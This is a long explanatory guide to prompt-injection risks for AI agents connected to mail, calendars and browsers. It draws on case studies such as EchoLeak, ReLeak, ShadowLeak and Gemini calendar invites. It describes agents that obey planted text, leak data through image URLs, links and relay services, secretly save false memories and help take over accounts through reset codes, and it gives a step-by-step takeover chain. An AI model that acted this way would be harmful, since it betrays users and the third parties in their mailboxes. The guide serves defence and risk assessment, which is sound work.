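The formula gives too high a figure in every row, mainly because p is an average over scenarios that differ greatly. In the screen test, attacks on Opus 5 succeeded about 15 times in 2,800 attempts. All of these successes came in one of the 14 scenarios, where about one attempt in 13 worked.

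Suppose ten people have each connected an agent. Nine of the agents always resist an attack, and the tenth obeys 5% of the time. The average success rate is 0.5%, so the formula predicts that 39% of the ten people will be successfully attacked at least once within 100 attempts each. The true share is about 10%, because nine are safe and the tenth is almost certain to be compromised. The formula overstates the danger to the group and badly understates it for the person with the vulnerable setup, who has no easy way to find out that theirs is vulnerable.

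Repeating the same text also raises the chance of success less than the formula assumes, because if a message fails against a particular agent, another copy will probably fail too. A message that has worked once is likely to work again. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same Claude and GPT models, at least half succeeded.

Learning may have the opposite effect and raise p from one attempt to the next, because an attacker who sees what failed can write something better. Participants in the competition kept succeeding at a roughly steady pace, with no sign that they were running out of ideas. One template, with minimal changes, worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. The attacks that beat Claude Opus 4.5 worked on the other models between 44% and 81% of the time, so an attacker can develop an attack on one model and then use it against people who have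 another.

Whether successes are independent hardly matters to an attacker who sends one message to each of many people. If the attacker sends a million messages and 10,000 reach a mailbox that an agent reads, a 0.5% success rate means that 50 agents are expected to follow the planted instructions, even if the successes are linked. A generic message would probably succeed less often than one tailored to the victim's conversation, but a much lower rate could still be worthwhile for the attacker.

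### Adaptive attacks and injected false data

Many early defences looked strong because their makers tested them on a fixed list of known attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr and colleagues showed that stronger attacks, adapted to each defence, could get past defences like these. According to Dziemian and colleagues, some of the defences beaten by adaptive attackers had previously been reported to have an attack success rate of zero.

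Developers have since changed how they test. Anthropic cites the 2025 paper in its system card for Opus 5 and warns that testing against a fixed set of attacks can give a false sense of security. Its tests for coding and screen use rely on Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan that improves with practice. Against Shade, the attack success rate in coding without safeguards fell from 7.03% for Opus 4.8 to 0.56% for Opus 5. This is good evidence of progress because Shade isn't limited to a list of old attacks.

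The coding test is less demanding than it sounds, though, because Shade developed its attacks against earlier models and Anthropic then used them on Opus 5. An attacker who practised on Opus 5 itself might do better. Anthropic had also run live contests in which people attacked earlier models when they were new, but the one for Opus 5 was still in preparation when the card came out. However, Anthropic points out that real attackers rarely know the setup they are targeting and risk detection with each attempt, which would make the test rates too high for most users.

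Some security companies still report successes against the latest models. PromptArmor says its *FrontierBreach* test, which is built around long office tasks, has the highest success rates against top models from every provider, including Gemini 4 Carbon, which it says no other known test has beaten. PromptArmor has a commercial reason to stress the danger, just as model developers have one to play it down.

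Most of these tests measure whether a model will obey a planted instruction. Choi and colleagues instead measured how often a model mistakes planted text for a trusted fact. In their email example, the body of a stranger's message makes the model perceive a second message, apparently from someone the user knows.

They tried this on six models with two common ways of arranging data. Attacks succeeded 31.3% to 43.3% of the time on JSON, a format that many tools use to return results, and 33.3% to 100% of the time on the structure of web pages. They then tested defences built to separate instructions from data. Planted instructions got past the best of these at most 0.7% of the time, but false data succeeded up to 50% of the time.

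The attackers in these tests knew the format the agent used, which Choi and colleagues consider realistic because an attacker can find it out. The results also came from particular models and defences, so the 50% figure may not apply to the newest products. The gap still matters to anyone reading a system card, because a model that ignores almost every planted command may still treat a planted fact as true.

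### What is known outside tests

Competitions and researchers' demonstrations don't measure how many people have lost anything, because the accounts affected are normally staged or the researchers' own.

The Google study that McKerchar cites is closer to everyday conditions and is reasonable evidence that people other than researchers are planting instructions on public web pages. But it counted attempts rather than victims, and an agent that loads such a page may ignore the instruction or lack the tools to carry it out.

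Victims may also be hard to count. The competition rewarded attacks that left no trace in the agent's answer, and a user whose client list was sent to a stranger may never connect the leak with asking the agent to summarise a document. Dziemian and colleagues note that most agents log the tools they use, but that the logs are too long and complicated for people to check effectively. A shortage of confirmed cases is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it would be for burglary, which victims usually notice.

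### Exposure, obedience and loss

A user can combine these pieces of evidence in a simple estimate:

risk = chance of exposure × chance of obedience × loss

Exposure means the agent reads an attacker's text during a given period. Obedience means it then does what the attacker wants, including by acting on a false claim. Loss is the resulting harm, which depends on the agent's tools.

Suppose a user has a 10% chance of meeting a competent attack this year, the model follows planted instructions 0.5% of the time, and the agent's access would let an attacker cause $20,000 of damage. The expected loss is 0.1 × 0.005 × $20,000, or $10 a year. On this estimate, most people would connect the account without hesitation.

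Almost all of that comfort depends on the middle number, which comes from somebody else's tests of a particular model and kind of tool. Even for one model, published figures for a single attempt range from zero to 17.8%. The number can change when the vendor updates the product. Attackers also influence it, because they decide what to write and how often to try.

A cautious user therefore sets the middle term to 1, assuming that the agent will obey any attacker whose text it reads. The expected loss in the example becomes $2,000, high enough to prompt a change. If the user then restricts the agent so it can do at most $200 of damage, the expected loss drops to $20, still assuming that every attack works. Restricting access gives nearly the same expected loss as trusting the 0.5%, and the user can check the restriction without knowing anything about the model.

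Exposure is harder to estimate than loss because no one has published a figure for how likely a given mailbox is to receive an attack. Users can still reduce their exposure by keeping an agent away from some sources.

Limits on loss also help when there is no attacker. OpenAI tested Astra in simulated workplaces with ambiguous instructions and confusingly similar files. Even with its usual policy on asking for confirmation, Astra produced an outcome that OpenAI classed as data exfiltration in 4.5% of cases. OpenAI made the tasks difficult on purpose, so such mistakes should be rarer in ordinary use, but a cap on what the agent can send or spend would reduce the damage they do.

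### Whether planning for success forbids too much

Taken literally, the cautious assumption seems to rule out most of what people want from an agent. If any stranger who sends an email can take control of the assistant that reads it, nobody should let an assistant read email. The assumption also makes no distinction between a model that fails once in 500 attempts and one that fails once in 12.

The recent improvement makes this objection stronger than it was in 2025. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* suggests, based on zero successful attacks in 129 scenarios, that the problem may be nearly solved in Anthropic's own browser products. The article also notes that OpenAI conceded in December that prompt injection may never be fully solved. Optimists could reasonably argue that people accept small risks from email and online banking every day, and that agents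 should not have to meet a stricter standard.

Assuming that an attack will succeed is a way to set limits, not a prediction that every attack will work. An assistant that reads newsletters and summarises them is easily acceptable under this assumption, because a hijacked summary does its owner little harm. One that can draft replies but not send them may also be acceptable. The assumption rules out only combinations of tools whose worst outcome the user couldn't accept, and narrowing a permission is often enough to make those combinations acceptable.

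After that, measured success rates can help a user decide whether to accept the remaining risk. Suppose a user wants an agent to manage their calendar, and the worst remaining outcome is a week of deleted appointments. They could restore most of these from a backup in an irritating afternoon. The convenience is probably worth that risk if the model resists nearly all known attacks, but if 8.5% of attempts succeeded against it, the user might prefer to give the agent read access only.

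A low success rate is not enough protection when the loss would be ruinous or permanent. Someone who would repeatedly accept a 0.5% chance of losing a small deposit may still refuse the same chance of losing their life's savings. Leaking other people's secrets is also permanent, because no backup can make them private again. In these cases, the user needs a limit that holds even if the model obeys the planted instruction.

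## How data leaves: outbound channels a user may not notice

To prevent data theft, such a limit has to cover every outbound channel the agent has. Checking only whether a tool can send messages, as many people would, misses some of them. In early 2025, researchers at Aim Security found a way to extract confidential data from Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant in Microsoft's office software. In *EchoLeak*, a case study of the flaw, Reddy and Gujral (2025) note that Copilot couldn't send emails on its own. Instead, the data left in the web address of an image.

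### Channels from most to least visible

The table lists the main outbound channels, roughly in order of how likely a user is to notice them.

| Channel | Where the data travels | What the user may notice |
|---|---|---|
| Sending an email or message | In the text or an attachment | A copy in the sent folder, unless the agent deletes it |
| Submitting a form | In a field, such as a comment box | The form, if the user is watching the browser |
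| Opening a web address | In the address | A page visit that looks routine |
| Loading an image | In the image's address | A picture or a broken-image icon |
| Showing a link for the user to click | In the address behind the link | The link's wording, but often not its address |
| Writing where others can read | In a shared document, calendar or code repository | One more edit or entry |
| Saving a file that another service later inspects | In a link inside the file | Probably nothing, because the other service makes the request |

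Developers have focused mostly on the obvious channels. According to an article reposted on SoylentNews, Copilot and most other assistants have a safeguard against sending emails or submitting forms that could leak data. Attackers responded by using links and images, which also trigger a request to a web server.

### How a few words travel inside a web address

A web address can carry text as well as identify a page. Suppose a user asks an agent for the weather in Port Isaac, a village in Cornwall. The agent requests an address that begins with the weather site's name and ends like this:

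`/forecast?place=port+isaac`

The site needs those last two words to know which forecast to return. The server's log will typically then contain a line such as:

`7 Dec 2026 09:14 GET /forecast?place=port+isaac`

GET, the standard command for fetching a page, sends the site an address that its server can log. Anyone who can read the log can see, for example, that somebody asked about Port Isaac at 9:14, along with any private text in the address. The page doesn't have to exist, because a server can return an error and still record the request. Encryption hides the address from other people on the network, but not from the site that receives it.

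In June 2026, the data security company Varonis described a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that worked this way. In its example, the title of an email containing a security code appeared in the attacker's server log.

A read-only tool can still send information. "Read-only" usually means that the tool can't change anything in an account or on a website, but fetching a page still sends a request to the site's owner, and a search tool sends its query to the search provider. A web address can hold thousands of characters, and an agent can request several in a row, so it can send much more than a few words.

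The request that carries data out may not pass through the user's device. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) discusses ShadowLeak, an attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research agent when it had access to Gmail and the web. Hidden text in an email led the agent to find sensitive data in the inbox and visit a web address containing that data. The agent ran on the provider's servers, so the visit might not appear in the user's browser or in an employer's monitoring of their computer. The researchers reported that the attack succeeded in all their repeated tests, which took place under controlled conditions.

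A website can also respond to the data it receives. The Hacker News' *Researchers Reveal Reprompt Attack Allowing Single-Click Data Exfiltration From Microsoft Copilot* (2026) describes another attack that Varonis discovered, this one on Microsoft's consumer chatbot. After the victim clicked a genuine Microsoft link, the attacker's server could keep asking the chatbot for more data, basing each request on earlier answers. This continued even after the victim closed the chat, and it required no connectors. Microsoft has fixed the flaw.

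One possible defence is to let an agent open only addresses that already exist, not ones it composes. That greatly reduces how much it can send per request, but the choice of address can still carry information. If a site has one page for "yes" and another for "no", its owner learns the answer by seeing which page the agent opens. The Hacker News reports that ZombieAgent, a variant of ShadowLeak, extracted data from ChatGPT this way, one character at a time. OpenAI's Safe Url and Lockdown Mode are both meant to restrict what web requests can carry.

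### Images and links in an answer

An agent can sometimes cause a web request without a web tool. Many chat apps display images in the model's answers by requesting them from the servers that hold them. If planted text leads the model to include an image whose address contains private data, the app sends that data when it tries to load the image. The user may see only a small or apparently broken image. Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON* traces this channel back to Bing Chat, an early Microsoft chatbot.

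A link can leak data in much the same way, but the user has to click it. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that a researcher found in February 2024. A phishing email led Copilot to search the user's inbox and put what it found into a link, using invisible characters. Clicking the link sent the data to the attacker. Microsoft fixed this in July 2024. Amazon dealt with a similar weakness in its business assistant, Amazon Q, by no longer making links clickable.

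Having to click the link gives the user a chance to stop the theft, but not a very good one. People click links in an assistant's answers to check its sources, and the link text may be a harmless phrase like "project summary". Most browsers show the full address when the user holds the pointer over a link. A long string of unfamiliar characters at the end is a reason not to click, although many legitimate addresses also have one.

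### EchoLeak and the defences it got past

In 2025, Aim Security's researchers discovered an attack on Copilot that they named EchoLeak. They told Fortune (2025) that they had spent about three months studying how Copilot worked. The attack began with an email to an employee whose Copilot could read their mail and work files. When the employee later asked Copilot an ordinary question, it retrieved the email along with internal documents. Text planted in the email led Copilot to put confidential details into the address of an image, and the employee's app sent those details out when it tried to load the image. Researchers call such an attack "zero-click" because the victim doesn't have to open the email or follow a link.

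EchoLeak got past three existing Microsoft defences: a filter that looked for planted instructions, a safeguard that removed outside links from Copilot's answers, and a Content Security Policy, which tells a browser which sites it may load images and other material from. The policy would have blocked a direct request to the attacker's server, but it allowed requests to Microsoft Teams. A Teams service that fetches previews of web pages then contacted the attacker's server on the browser's behalf.

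Willison (2025) and Reddy and Gujral both describe the restriction on images as already in place before EchoLeak, although TechRadar's *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* presents it as Microsoft's response. Without the restriction, the attackers would have had no reason to go through Teams. According to Reddy and Gujral, Microsoft's later changes included removing certain links and embedded images from incoming outside content. Microsoft also reportedly added options to stop Copilot from using external communications in some contexts.

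Microsoft rated EchoLeak's severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5. Microsoft finished fixing EchoLeak on its own servers in May 2025, a month before the public disclosure, and said it had no evidence that anyone had used the flaw against customers.

### ReLeak and the use of trusted services

The same research team later joined Cato Networks, which bought Aim Security in September 2025. On 3 December 2026, *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) presented three more zero-click flaws in Microsoft 365 Copilot. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Three Zero-Click Vulnerabilities Discovered in Microsoft 365 Copilot*, the team used AI agents to write and test malicious emails. Each flaw could expose emails, documents, financial information and anything else the victim's Microsoft 365 permissions let Copilot read, without the victim approving anything.

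The flaws differed in how the data got out:

| Flaw | Where Copilot put the data | What contacted the attacker's server | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | The address of an image | A Microsoft Teams preview service | May 2025 |
| ReLeak, through images | The address of an image | Microsoft's search engine, Bing | 15 November 2026 |
| ReLeak, through documents | A link inside a file it created | Microsoft's background file processing | 11 November 2026 |
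| ReLeak, through code | A program it wrote and ran | The program itself | 17 September 2026 |

The image flaw closely resembled EchoLeak but used Bing instead of Teams. (TechRadar mentions Teams here too, but Infosecurity Magazine and the Italian site Punto Informatico both name Bing.) Bing was already the relay in the flaw Varonis described in June, so Microsoft had recent warning that this trusted service could send data out.

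In the document flaw, Copilot created a Word, Excel, PowerPoint or PDF file containing a link with confidential data in its address. Punto Informatico's *ReLeak* reports that the file was saved to OneDrive or SharePoint, Microsoft's storage services, where a background process opened the link. This could happen after the chat had ended, so a user who watched the whole conversation could still have missed the theft.

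The code flaw involved a sandbox where Copilot could run programs. According to Microsoft's documentation, the sandbox blocked outgoing network traffic, but the researchers found a way for a program inside it to reach the internet. A careful reader of the documentation would have wrongly concluded that this channel didn't exist.

Cato said it was not aware of any affected customers. That is reassuring, but it doesn't show that nobody used the flaws, particularly since Microsoft's own services made some of the outside requests. Cato also sells AI security products, which gives it a reason to emphasise the danger. But there is good evidence that the flaws were real, since Microsoft patched all three and rated the code flaw 8.6 out of 10 for severity. The full public records for the other two had not appeared when Infosecurity Magazine published its article.

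### Why closing one channel leaves others

Microsoft's restriction on images controls what a browser may load, so it doesn't affect a background process that opens links in saved files or a program running in a sandbox. According to Infosecurity Magazine, any of the three ReLeak flaws could work without the others, so fixing one would have left an attacker with two more. The researchers concluded that as Copilot gains more ways to act, there are more ways for data to leak through the same familiar weakness.

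Individual fixes still help, because every closed channel makes an attack harder, and an ordinary fraudster may give up where a research team would keep going. Specialists needed months to find EchoLeak, and Microsoft fixed all the ReLeak flaws within four months of the first report. But users can't inspect a vendor's background services, so they are unlikely to know every channel a product has. If an assistant can browse, create files and run code, it is safer to assume that some outbound channel remains open and to limit the private data the assistant can read.

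The flaws in Microsoft 365 Copilot mainly concerned organisations, but personal accounts have similar problems. TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions about itself* covers CoSnitch, a set of flaws that Varonis found in the consumer version of Copilot. A victim had to click a malicious link, which made Copilot send data to the attacker. If the victim had connected no other apps, the attacker could get only what the victim had shared in chats with Copilot. If the victim had connected Gmail, Google Drive and a calendar, the attacker could also target stored files, appointments and passwords in emails. Microsoft has patched CoSnitch too.

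### When writing is not an outbound channel

Some tools can write data without giving an attacker a way to receive it. If an agent adds a reminder to a calendar that only the user can see, saves a draft in the user's mailbox, or writes a plain-text note in a private folder, that action doesn't disclose anything by itself. It may still cause harm, for example by overwriting something important.

Whether a write also discloses data depends on who can read it. A calendar reminder becomes an outbound channel if the agent can invite guests or if outsiders can see the calendar. Researchers have demonstrated this route with Google's Gemini. A shared document is a channel if an attacker can open it, and so is a pull request (a proposed change to a software project) if the project is public. A document that only the user's family can read is normally not a channel, provided the user trusts all of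 them with the information.

Sharing settings can be misleading, however. A folder may pass its permissions on to every new file inside it, and a document that "anyone with the link" can open has no fixed audience. Permissions can also change later. If an agent copies bank details into private holiday notes in March and the user shares the notes with a travel group in June, the group can see the bank details.

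ReLeak's document flaw shows that a file in private storage can leak data even if no outsider can open it, because another service may follow a link inside it. A private note can also leak data when the user opens it, if the notes app automatically loads images from other sites. So a write is not an outbound channel if only trusted people can see the result and no app or service will contact an outside address because of it. Plain text that nothing else processes meets this test most easily.

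### Questions for finding a tool's channels

You should be able to answer most of the questions below from the connector's permission screen and its maker's help pages. If you can't answer one, it is safer to assume the answer is yes.

- Can the tool send, post, comment, share or invite, including to people the user has never contacted?
- Can it submit forms, run web searches or open web pages? If it opens pages, can it compose the addresses itself?
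- Does the app that displays the agent's answers load images from outside sites?
- Does the app show clickable links, and can the user see the full address before clicking?
- Who can read what the tool writes, and does anything it creates inherit wider sharing settings?
- Does another service preview, scan, convert or synchronise the files it saves, and could that service open links inside them?
- Can the agent run code, and can that code reach the internet?

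## Email and calendar: the worst case for each permission

An attacker who can read a mailbox when a password-reset or sign-in email arrives can often get into the owner's other accounts. Most online services let users reset a forgotten password through an emailed link or code, and some have no passwords and email a new code at every sign-in. Permission to send from the mailbox lets an attacker write to the owner's family, customers and bank in the owner's name.

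*Engineering Robustness into Personal Agents with the AI Workflow Store* (Geambasu, Raykova and colleagues, 2026) calls the inbox an "untrusted channel". In its example, an agent searching for an Airbnb that Bob recommended by email finds an attacker's message instead. Depending on the permissions the user has granted, that message could lead the agent to book a different property, forward the inbox or transfer money.

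### How one email can open another account

Suppose an attacker wants to get into the victim's account at an online shop, and the victim's agent can read email and load web pages.

1. The attacker sends an email containing planted text, and the agent reads it while summarising the inbox. The agent needs permission to read mail.
2. The attacker enters the victim's address on the shop's sign-in page and claims to have forgotten the password. Anyone can do this without any permission.
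3. The shop emails a reset link or code to the victim.
4. The agent, following the planted text, finds and opens the shop's email. Permission to read mail is enough for this too.
5. The agent passes the link or code to the attacker. For this it needs an outbound channel, such as permission to send mail or a tool that loads web addresses.
6. The attacker sets a new password and signs in.
7. If the agent can delete or archive mail, it may also hide the shop's notice that the password has changed.

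Stealing a reset code requires only permission to read mail and one outbound channel. Timing is harder, because reset codes often expire within minutes and the agent has to be reading mail during that time. An agent that checks the inbox on a schedule gives the attacker more chances than one that runs only when asked.

Zenity Labs' *Account Takeover via Claude in Chrome* describes takeovers of Slack, X and Claude.ai accounts. Each began with one planted email and a user who asked Claude to summarise recent messages. The researchers reset the password on X and used the emailed sign-in code or link on Slack and Claude.ai. The Claude.ai account was the most valuable because it gave access to the victim's chat history and every connector they had authorised.

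Claude in Chrome operates the user's browser, and the attack ran code there, which an ordinary mail connector can't do. But the only mailbox access the attack needed was permission to read new messages. Zenity Labs concludes that any service with email-based sign-in is vulnerable, but that is too broad for accounts that also have a good second factor.

A second factor is an extra proof of identity that a service requires at sign-in. It stops the attack at step 6 if the agent can't get it. A code generated by an authenticator app on the user's phone meets this condition, and so does a physical security key. A code sent by text message also works unless the user's texts are copied somewhere the agent can read. An emailed code doesn't help because it arrives in the mailbox the agent can already read.

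The second factor has to protect the shop account. One on the mailbox doesn't stop the agent, which already has access. Some services also let people who have lost their phone recover an account by email alone, which defeats the second factor. Users can check for this by reading the recovery options for their most important accounts, starting with their bank.

### What Google and Microsoft permissions allow

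When a user adds a connector, Google or Microsoft shows a screen listing the permissions the connector requests. Some of these cover more than the user might expect.

| What the connector is for | Gmail permission | Microsoft permission |
|---|---|---|
| Reading mail | Reading only, including mailbox settings | Reading only |
| Writing drafts | Also allows sending | Also allows reading and deleting, but not sending |
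| Sending mail | Available without reading | Available without reading |
| Archiving or deleting | Also allows reading, drafting and sending | The same permission as for drafts |
| Changing mail rules | A separate settings permission | A separate settings permission |

According to Google's documentation, the Gmail permission for managing drafts also covers sending. A connector advertised as only drafting replies must therefore request a permission that also lets it send them. Microsoft separates the two permissions, as a developer points out in the forum thread *Why is Mail.ReadWrite required for sending emails via Microsoft Graph API?*, but some connectors request more than Microsoft requires. According to the thread, the software company Nylas asked for permission to manage drafts even from customers who only needed to send email.

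A permission limits what a connector can do, and the agent can use only the tools the connector provides within that limit. If a Gmail connector has a drafting tool but no sending tool, planted text can't make the agent send anything through it. That protection depends on the connector's maker, who could add a sending tool later without needing a new permission. Users can check the permission screen for what the connector could do and the tool list for what the agent can do now.

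One of Gmail's less familiar permissions shows an app the headers of each message but not the body. Headers include the subject line, where some services put sign-in codes, so even this access can be enough for an account takeover. Another lets an app add emails to the mailbox, which could include a message forged to look like it came from the user's bank.

### Reading mail

An agent that can only read mail may still mislead its owner. ReversingLabs, a security company, reports on a demonstration in which an email summary looked normal but contained invented numbers and dates.

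The false information may last longer if the agent has a memory. The Hacker News' *New MemGhost Attack Plants Persistent False Memories in AI Agents* (2026) describes an attack in which one email makes an agent save a false note about the user without mentioning it in its reply. The agent then relies on the note in later sessions. In one example, the false note was that the user's daily limit on the payment service Zelle had risen to $10,000.

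An attack counted as successful only if the agent saved the note, didn't mention it, and later gave an answer influenced by it. Over 56 test cases, this happened in 87.5% of runs on the agent OpenClaw with GPT-5.4, and in 71.4% on another agent with Claude Sonnet 4.6. These agents were working in the background, and attacks generally succeeded less often when the user could see the reply. The tests began with the email already in the inbox, so they didn't measure how many such emails a spam filter would stop.

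With web access, the agent can also send the contents of the mailbox to an attacker, as ChatGPT's Deep Research agent did in the ShadowLeak attack. Radware's *ShadowLeak* describes a test the security company's researchers set up in June 2025. The inbox contained an HR message with an employee's name and address, and an attacker's email disguised as routine work on a restructuring. When the user asked for research on that day's emails about the process for new employees, the agent took the name and address from the HR message and sent them to the researchers' server without asking the user.

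OpenAI says the attack worked 50% of the time in testing with this request, while Radware claims 100% for its final version. They may have tested different versions, since the researchers sent OpenAI a more reliable one the day after their first report. Both figures come from a request that suited the attacker, because it had the agent check every source that might be relevant, and the researchers had failed several times before they found an email that worked. Neither figure is therefore a general success rate for attacks by email.

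OpenAI fixed the flaw in early August 2025 and marked it resolved on 3 September. SecurityWeek's *ChatGPT Targeted in Server-Side Data Theft Attack* also reports the fix. OpenAI's check for private information in outgoing web requests now covers Deep Research's searches and page visits.

The leaked address belonged to an employee mentioned in somebody else's mailbox. Such people can't choose whether the mailbox's owner connects an agent, and they may never learn of the theft. Willison's *Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails* describes a larger leak from an email assistant. When a user asked it to summarise recent mail, a planted email made it send an attacker the contents of dozens of other messages, including financial, legal and medical information. Superhuman has fixed this flaw. A doctor, lawyer or landlord who connects a work mailbox exposes everyone who writes to them to the same risk.

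### Drafting and sending mail

If an agent can draft emails but not send them, the worst case is that the user sends a tampered draft without reading it carefully. An attacker could, for example, have the agent change the bank details in a reply to a customer. If the agent also has web access, the injected instructions can come from a web page as well as an email, and the agent can use the web to leak any mail it can read, even if the user never sends the draft.

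Permission to send lets an agent send email without the user checking it first. If the agent can also read mail, it can leak the mailbox without web access. In *Phishing for Lobsters*, Yashar (2026) tested an OpenClaw agent called Pinchy in four simulated phishing attacks for Varonis. Pinchy gave away customer records and keys to a cloud service, all fake data made for the test.

*What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant* (Irarrázaval, 2026) describes a much larger public test with a different result. Irarrázaval invited strangers to email his OpenClaw assistant and try to obtain a secret file. More than 2,000 people sent over 6,000 emails, and nobody obtained the file. The assistant ran on Claude Opus 4.6 with a few lines of security instructions. Irarrázaval had told it not to reply, but it had the ability to. He says the experiment left him less worried about prompt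 injection.

His result is good evidence that a resistant model can withstand many amateur attacks. But the assistant had an unusually clear warning. Its instructions named the secret file, and after about 500 emails it wrote that it was probably part of a security exercise. Batching the emails also made it more suspicious, so he gave each email a fresh context window. An attacker who wants one sign-in code from a normal inbox would be harder to spot.

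An attacker may also use the mailbox to defraud other people. Recipients who check the sender will see the user's real address, and a reply in an existing conversation is even more convincing. *Thread Hijacking*, from Darktrace, which sells protection against such attacks, describes how criminals already exploit trusted conversations. In one case, which began with a hijacked account, the company detected a suspicious sign-in and a new mail rule on a public holiday, when the customer's security team was probably off duty. If an agent can send mail, the attacker might not need to sign in at all.

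Someone who pays a forged invoice may not get the money back, and the user can't unsend the email. An agent that can send email but not read it is less dangerous, because it can't search old conversations for a plausible pretext. But if it also has web access, an instruction planted on a web page could make it send fraudulent messages in the user's name.

### Deleting mail and changing its rules

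Archiving a message only moves it out of the inbox, but the user may then miss it, much as in the hidden-deadline attack from the Gray Swan competition. An attacker who has taken over an account could use the same permission to hide the warnings that follow.

Google allows permanent deletion only with full access to the mailbox. An agent with the narrower permission can move messages to the trash, where the user can recover them for a limited time. The narrower permission also limits the damage from an agent's own mistakes. Geambasu and colleagues mention an agent that deleted an entire inbox when asked to remove one confidential message.

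Mail rules are easier to overlook because they keep running after the agent has finished. An attacker could have the agent create a rule that forwards every new message, including password resets, to an outside address. Disconnecting the agent doesn't remove the rule. Rules can therefore send data out even if the agent has no web access and can't send mail.

Microsoft requires a mailbox settings permission to create these rules on both work and personal accounts. The reference page *MailboxSettings.ReadWrite* reproduces the permission's description, which says that it "does not include permission to send mail". This is accurate but falsely reassuring, since a rule can forward mail if the account allows it. Users can generally grant this permission themselves.

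Gmail also has a separate permission for settings and filters. Google reserves its most sensitive settings, including who else can manage the mailbox, for software that a company's administrators control. That makes it harder for a connector on a personal account to give someone else access to the mailbox, but a prompt injection could still create a filter that archives every message from the user's bank. Few assistants need to change mail settings, so it is worth asking why one requests this permission before granting it.

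### When an email sets off other tools

A planted email can also trigger tools unrelated to email. In October 2026, Fadilpašić reported that researchers at Salt Labs had bypassed the guardrails of the agent Manus with a single email.

The possible damage depends on what Manus can reach, which may include files or accounts unrelated to the mailbox. The flaw was found in a research demonstration, which doesn't show how often such an attack would succeed. Before connecting a mailbox to Manus, a user should check that the company has confirmed a fix.

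### Calendar permissions

Nylas' *Google OAuth scopes* explains that Google's mail and calendar permissions are independent, so someone who only wants help with scheduling can keep the mailbox disconnected. But strangers can still reach the agent through calendar invitations.

An agent that can only read the calendar might give a false answer and cause the user to miss an appointment. If it also has web access, it could tell an attacker where the user will be, whom they are meeting and when their home will be empty. Entries may also contain links that let an uninvited person join a video call.

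An assistant that can create calendar events can leak data even without web access. In January 2026, the security company Miggo disclosed an attack on Google's assistant Gemini, which could read and create events in Google Calendar. Miggo's *Weaponizing Calendar Invites* describes a test in which researchers sent the target an invitation with planted text in its description. The text had no effect until the user asked Gemini an ordinary question, such as whether they were free on Saturday. Gemini then summarised the user's meetings for a chosen day, including private ones, and copied the summary into a new event. It told the user only that the time was free.

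Miggo says the attacker could see the new event in many companies' calendar set-ups. The copy would have stayed private on a personal calendar that nobody else can view, unless the agent had also invited the attacker. Google already used a separate language model to detect malicious instructions, but the attack got past it. SecurityWeek's *Weaponized Invite Enabled Calendar Data Theft via Google Gemini* reports that Google confirmed and addressed the flaw. The demonstration shows the attack was possible, but Miggo gives no success rate.

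Permission to create or edit events normally includes inviting guests. Each guest receives the event's title and description, so a hijacked agent can send private details to an attacker by inviting them to an event. It could also invite the user's contacts to an event containing the attacker's instructions, which their own agents might read.

The damage may spread beyond the calendar if the assistant has other tools. Daily Security Review's *Google Calendar Invites Let Researchers Hijack Gemini in Stealthy Prompt-Injection Attack* describes an earlier case in which researchers stole email and controlled smart-home devices by planting text in an event's title. Google says it has fixed that flaw too.

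### Worst cases by permission

The table assumes that the agent can read text from strangers and follows any instructions in it. "Alone" means the agent has no web access and no permission from another row, except that permission to draft, send, archive or delete mail usually comes with permission to read it.

| Permission | Worst case alone | Worst case with web access | Can it be reversed? | Would the user notice? |
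|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read mail | A false summary leads to a wrong payment | Theft of messages and takeover of other accounts | Some accounts can be recovered, but leaked data can't | Perhaps only when an account stops working |
| Draft mail | The user sends a reply with altered bank details | The same, plus theft of messages | Yes, until the user sends the draft | Only by reading it carefully |
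| Send mail | Theft of messages and fraud in the user's name | The same, with web pages as another way in | No | Perhaps from the sent folder or a puzzled reply |
| Archive or delete mail | A missed warning or loss of the mailbox | Account takeover with the warnings hidden | Usually, unless deletion is permanent | Only if they miss a particular message |
| Change mail rules | Every future message goes to an attacker, if the account allows it | The same, plus anything else the agent can read | The rule can be removed, but leaked data can't be recovered | Only by checking the settings |
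| Read calendar | A missed appointment | An attacker learns the user's movements and contacts | Leaked data can't be recovered | Probably not |
| Create or edit events | Lost appointments, or private details in an event that others can see | Theft of private details even from an unshared calendar | Events can often be restored, but leaked data can't be recovered | Perhaps, if they look at the right date |
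| Invite guests | Private details or planted text sent to other people | The same, with web requests as another way out | An event can be cancelled, but guests may already have read it | Perhaps from the guest list or a reply |

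## Browser assistants: acting inside accounts that are already signed in

A mail or calendar connector comes with a list of permissions that the user can read before agreeing. A browser assistant may never show such a list for a particular account, because it can use the account without a connector. It reads pages, clicks, types and opens tabs in the user's own browser, so it can do most of what the user could do there. Some assistants are part of a browser, including Perplexity's Comet, Opera Neon, Gemini in Chrome and Copilot in Edge. Anthropic's Claude in Chrome, which some sources call Claude for Chrome, is an extension, a small program that the user adds to a browser.

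### Signed-in sites as the assistant's reach

After a user signs in to a website, the site normally gives the browser a cookie, a small piece of data that identifies the user. The browser sends the cookie with each later request, so the site doesn't ask for the password again until the sign-in expires. A bank may end the sign-in after a few minutes, but a mail service or online shop may keep it active for weeks, and closing the tab usually doesn't sign the user out.

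An assistant that works in the user's browser uses the user's cookies. If the user has refused to add a Gmail connector but is signed in to Gmail, the assistant can still open the mailbox. It can also change the mailbox's settings, which a read-only connector couldn't do.

A browser assistant can also reach sites that it can sign in to by itself. A password manager may fill in the password, or the site may email a sign-in code to a mailbox that the assistant can open. Users can work out what the assistant can reach by listing the accounts that the browser could open without them typing or approving anything.

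### Why the browser's separation of sites doesn't help

A browser often has pages from several sites open at once, and it has to stop a dubious site from reading the user's mail in the next tab. It does this with the same-origin policy, a rule that generally prevents code on one website from reading another website's pages. The policy has done this job for three decades, according to Zenity, a company that sells security for AI agents. But it controls code, and planted text can get around it through the agent:

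1. The agent reads a hotel's web page, and the page's text enters the context window.
2. Planted text on the page leads the agent to open the user's mail in another tab. The browser allows this because the user may visit any site.
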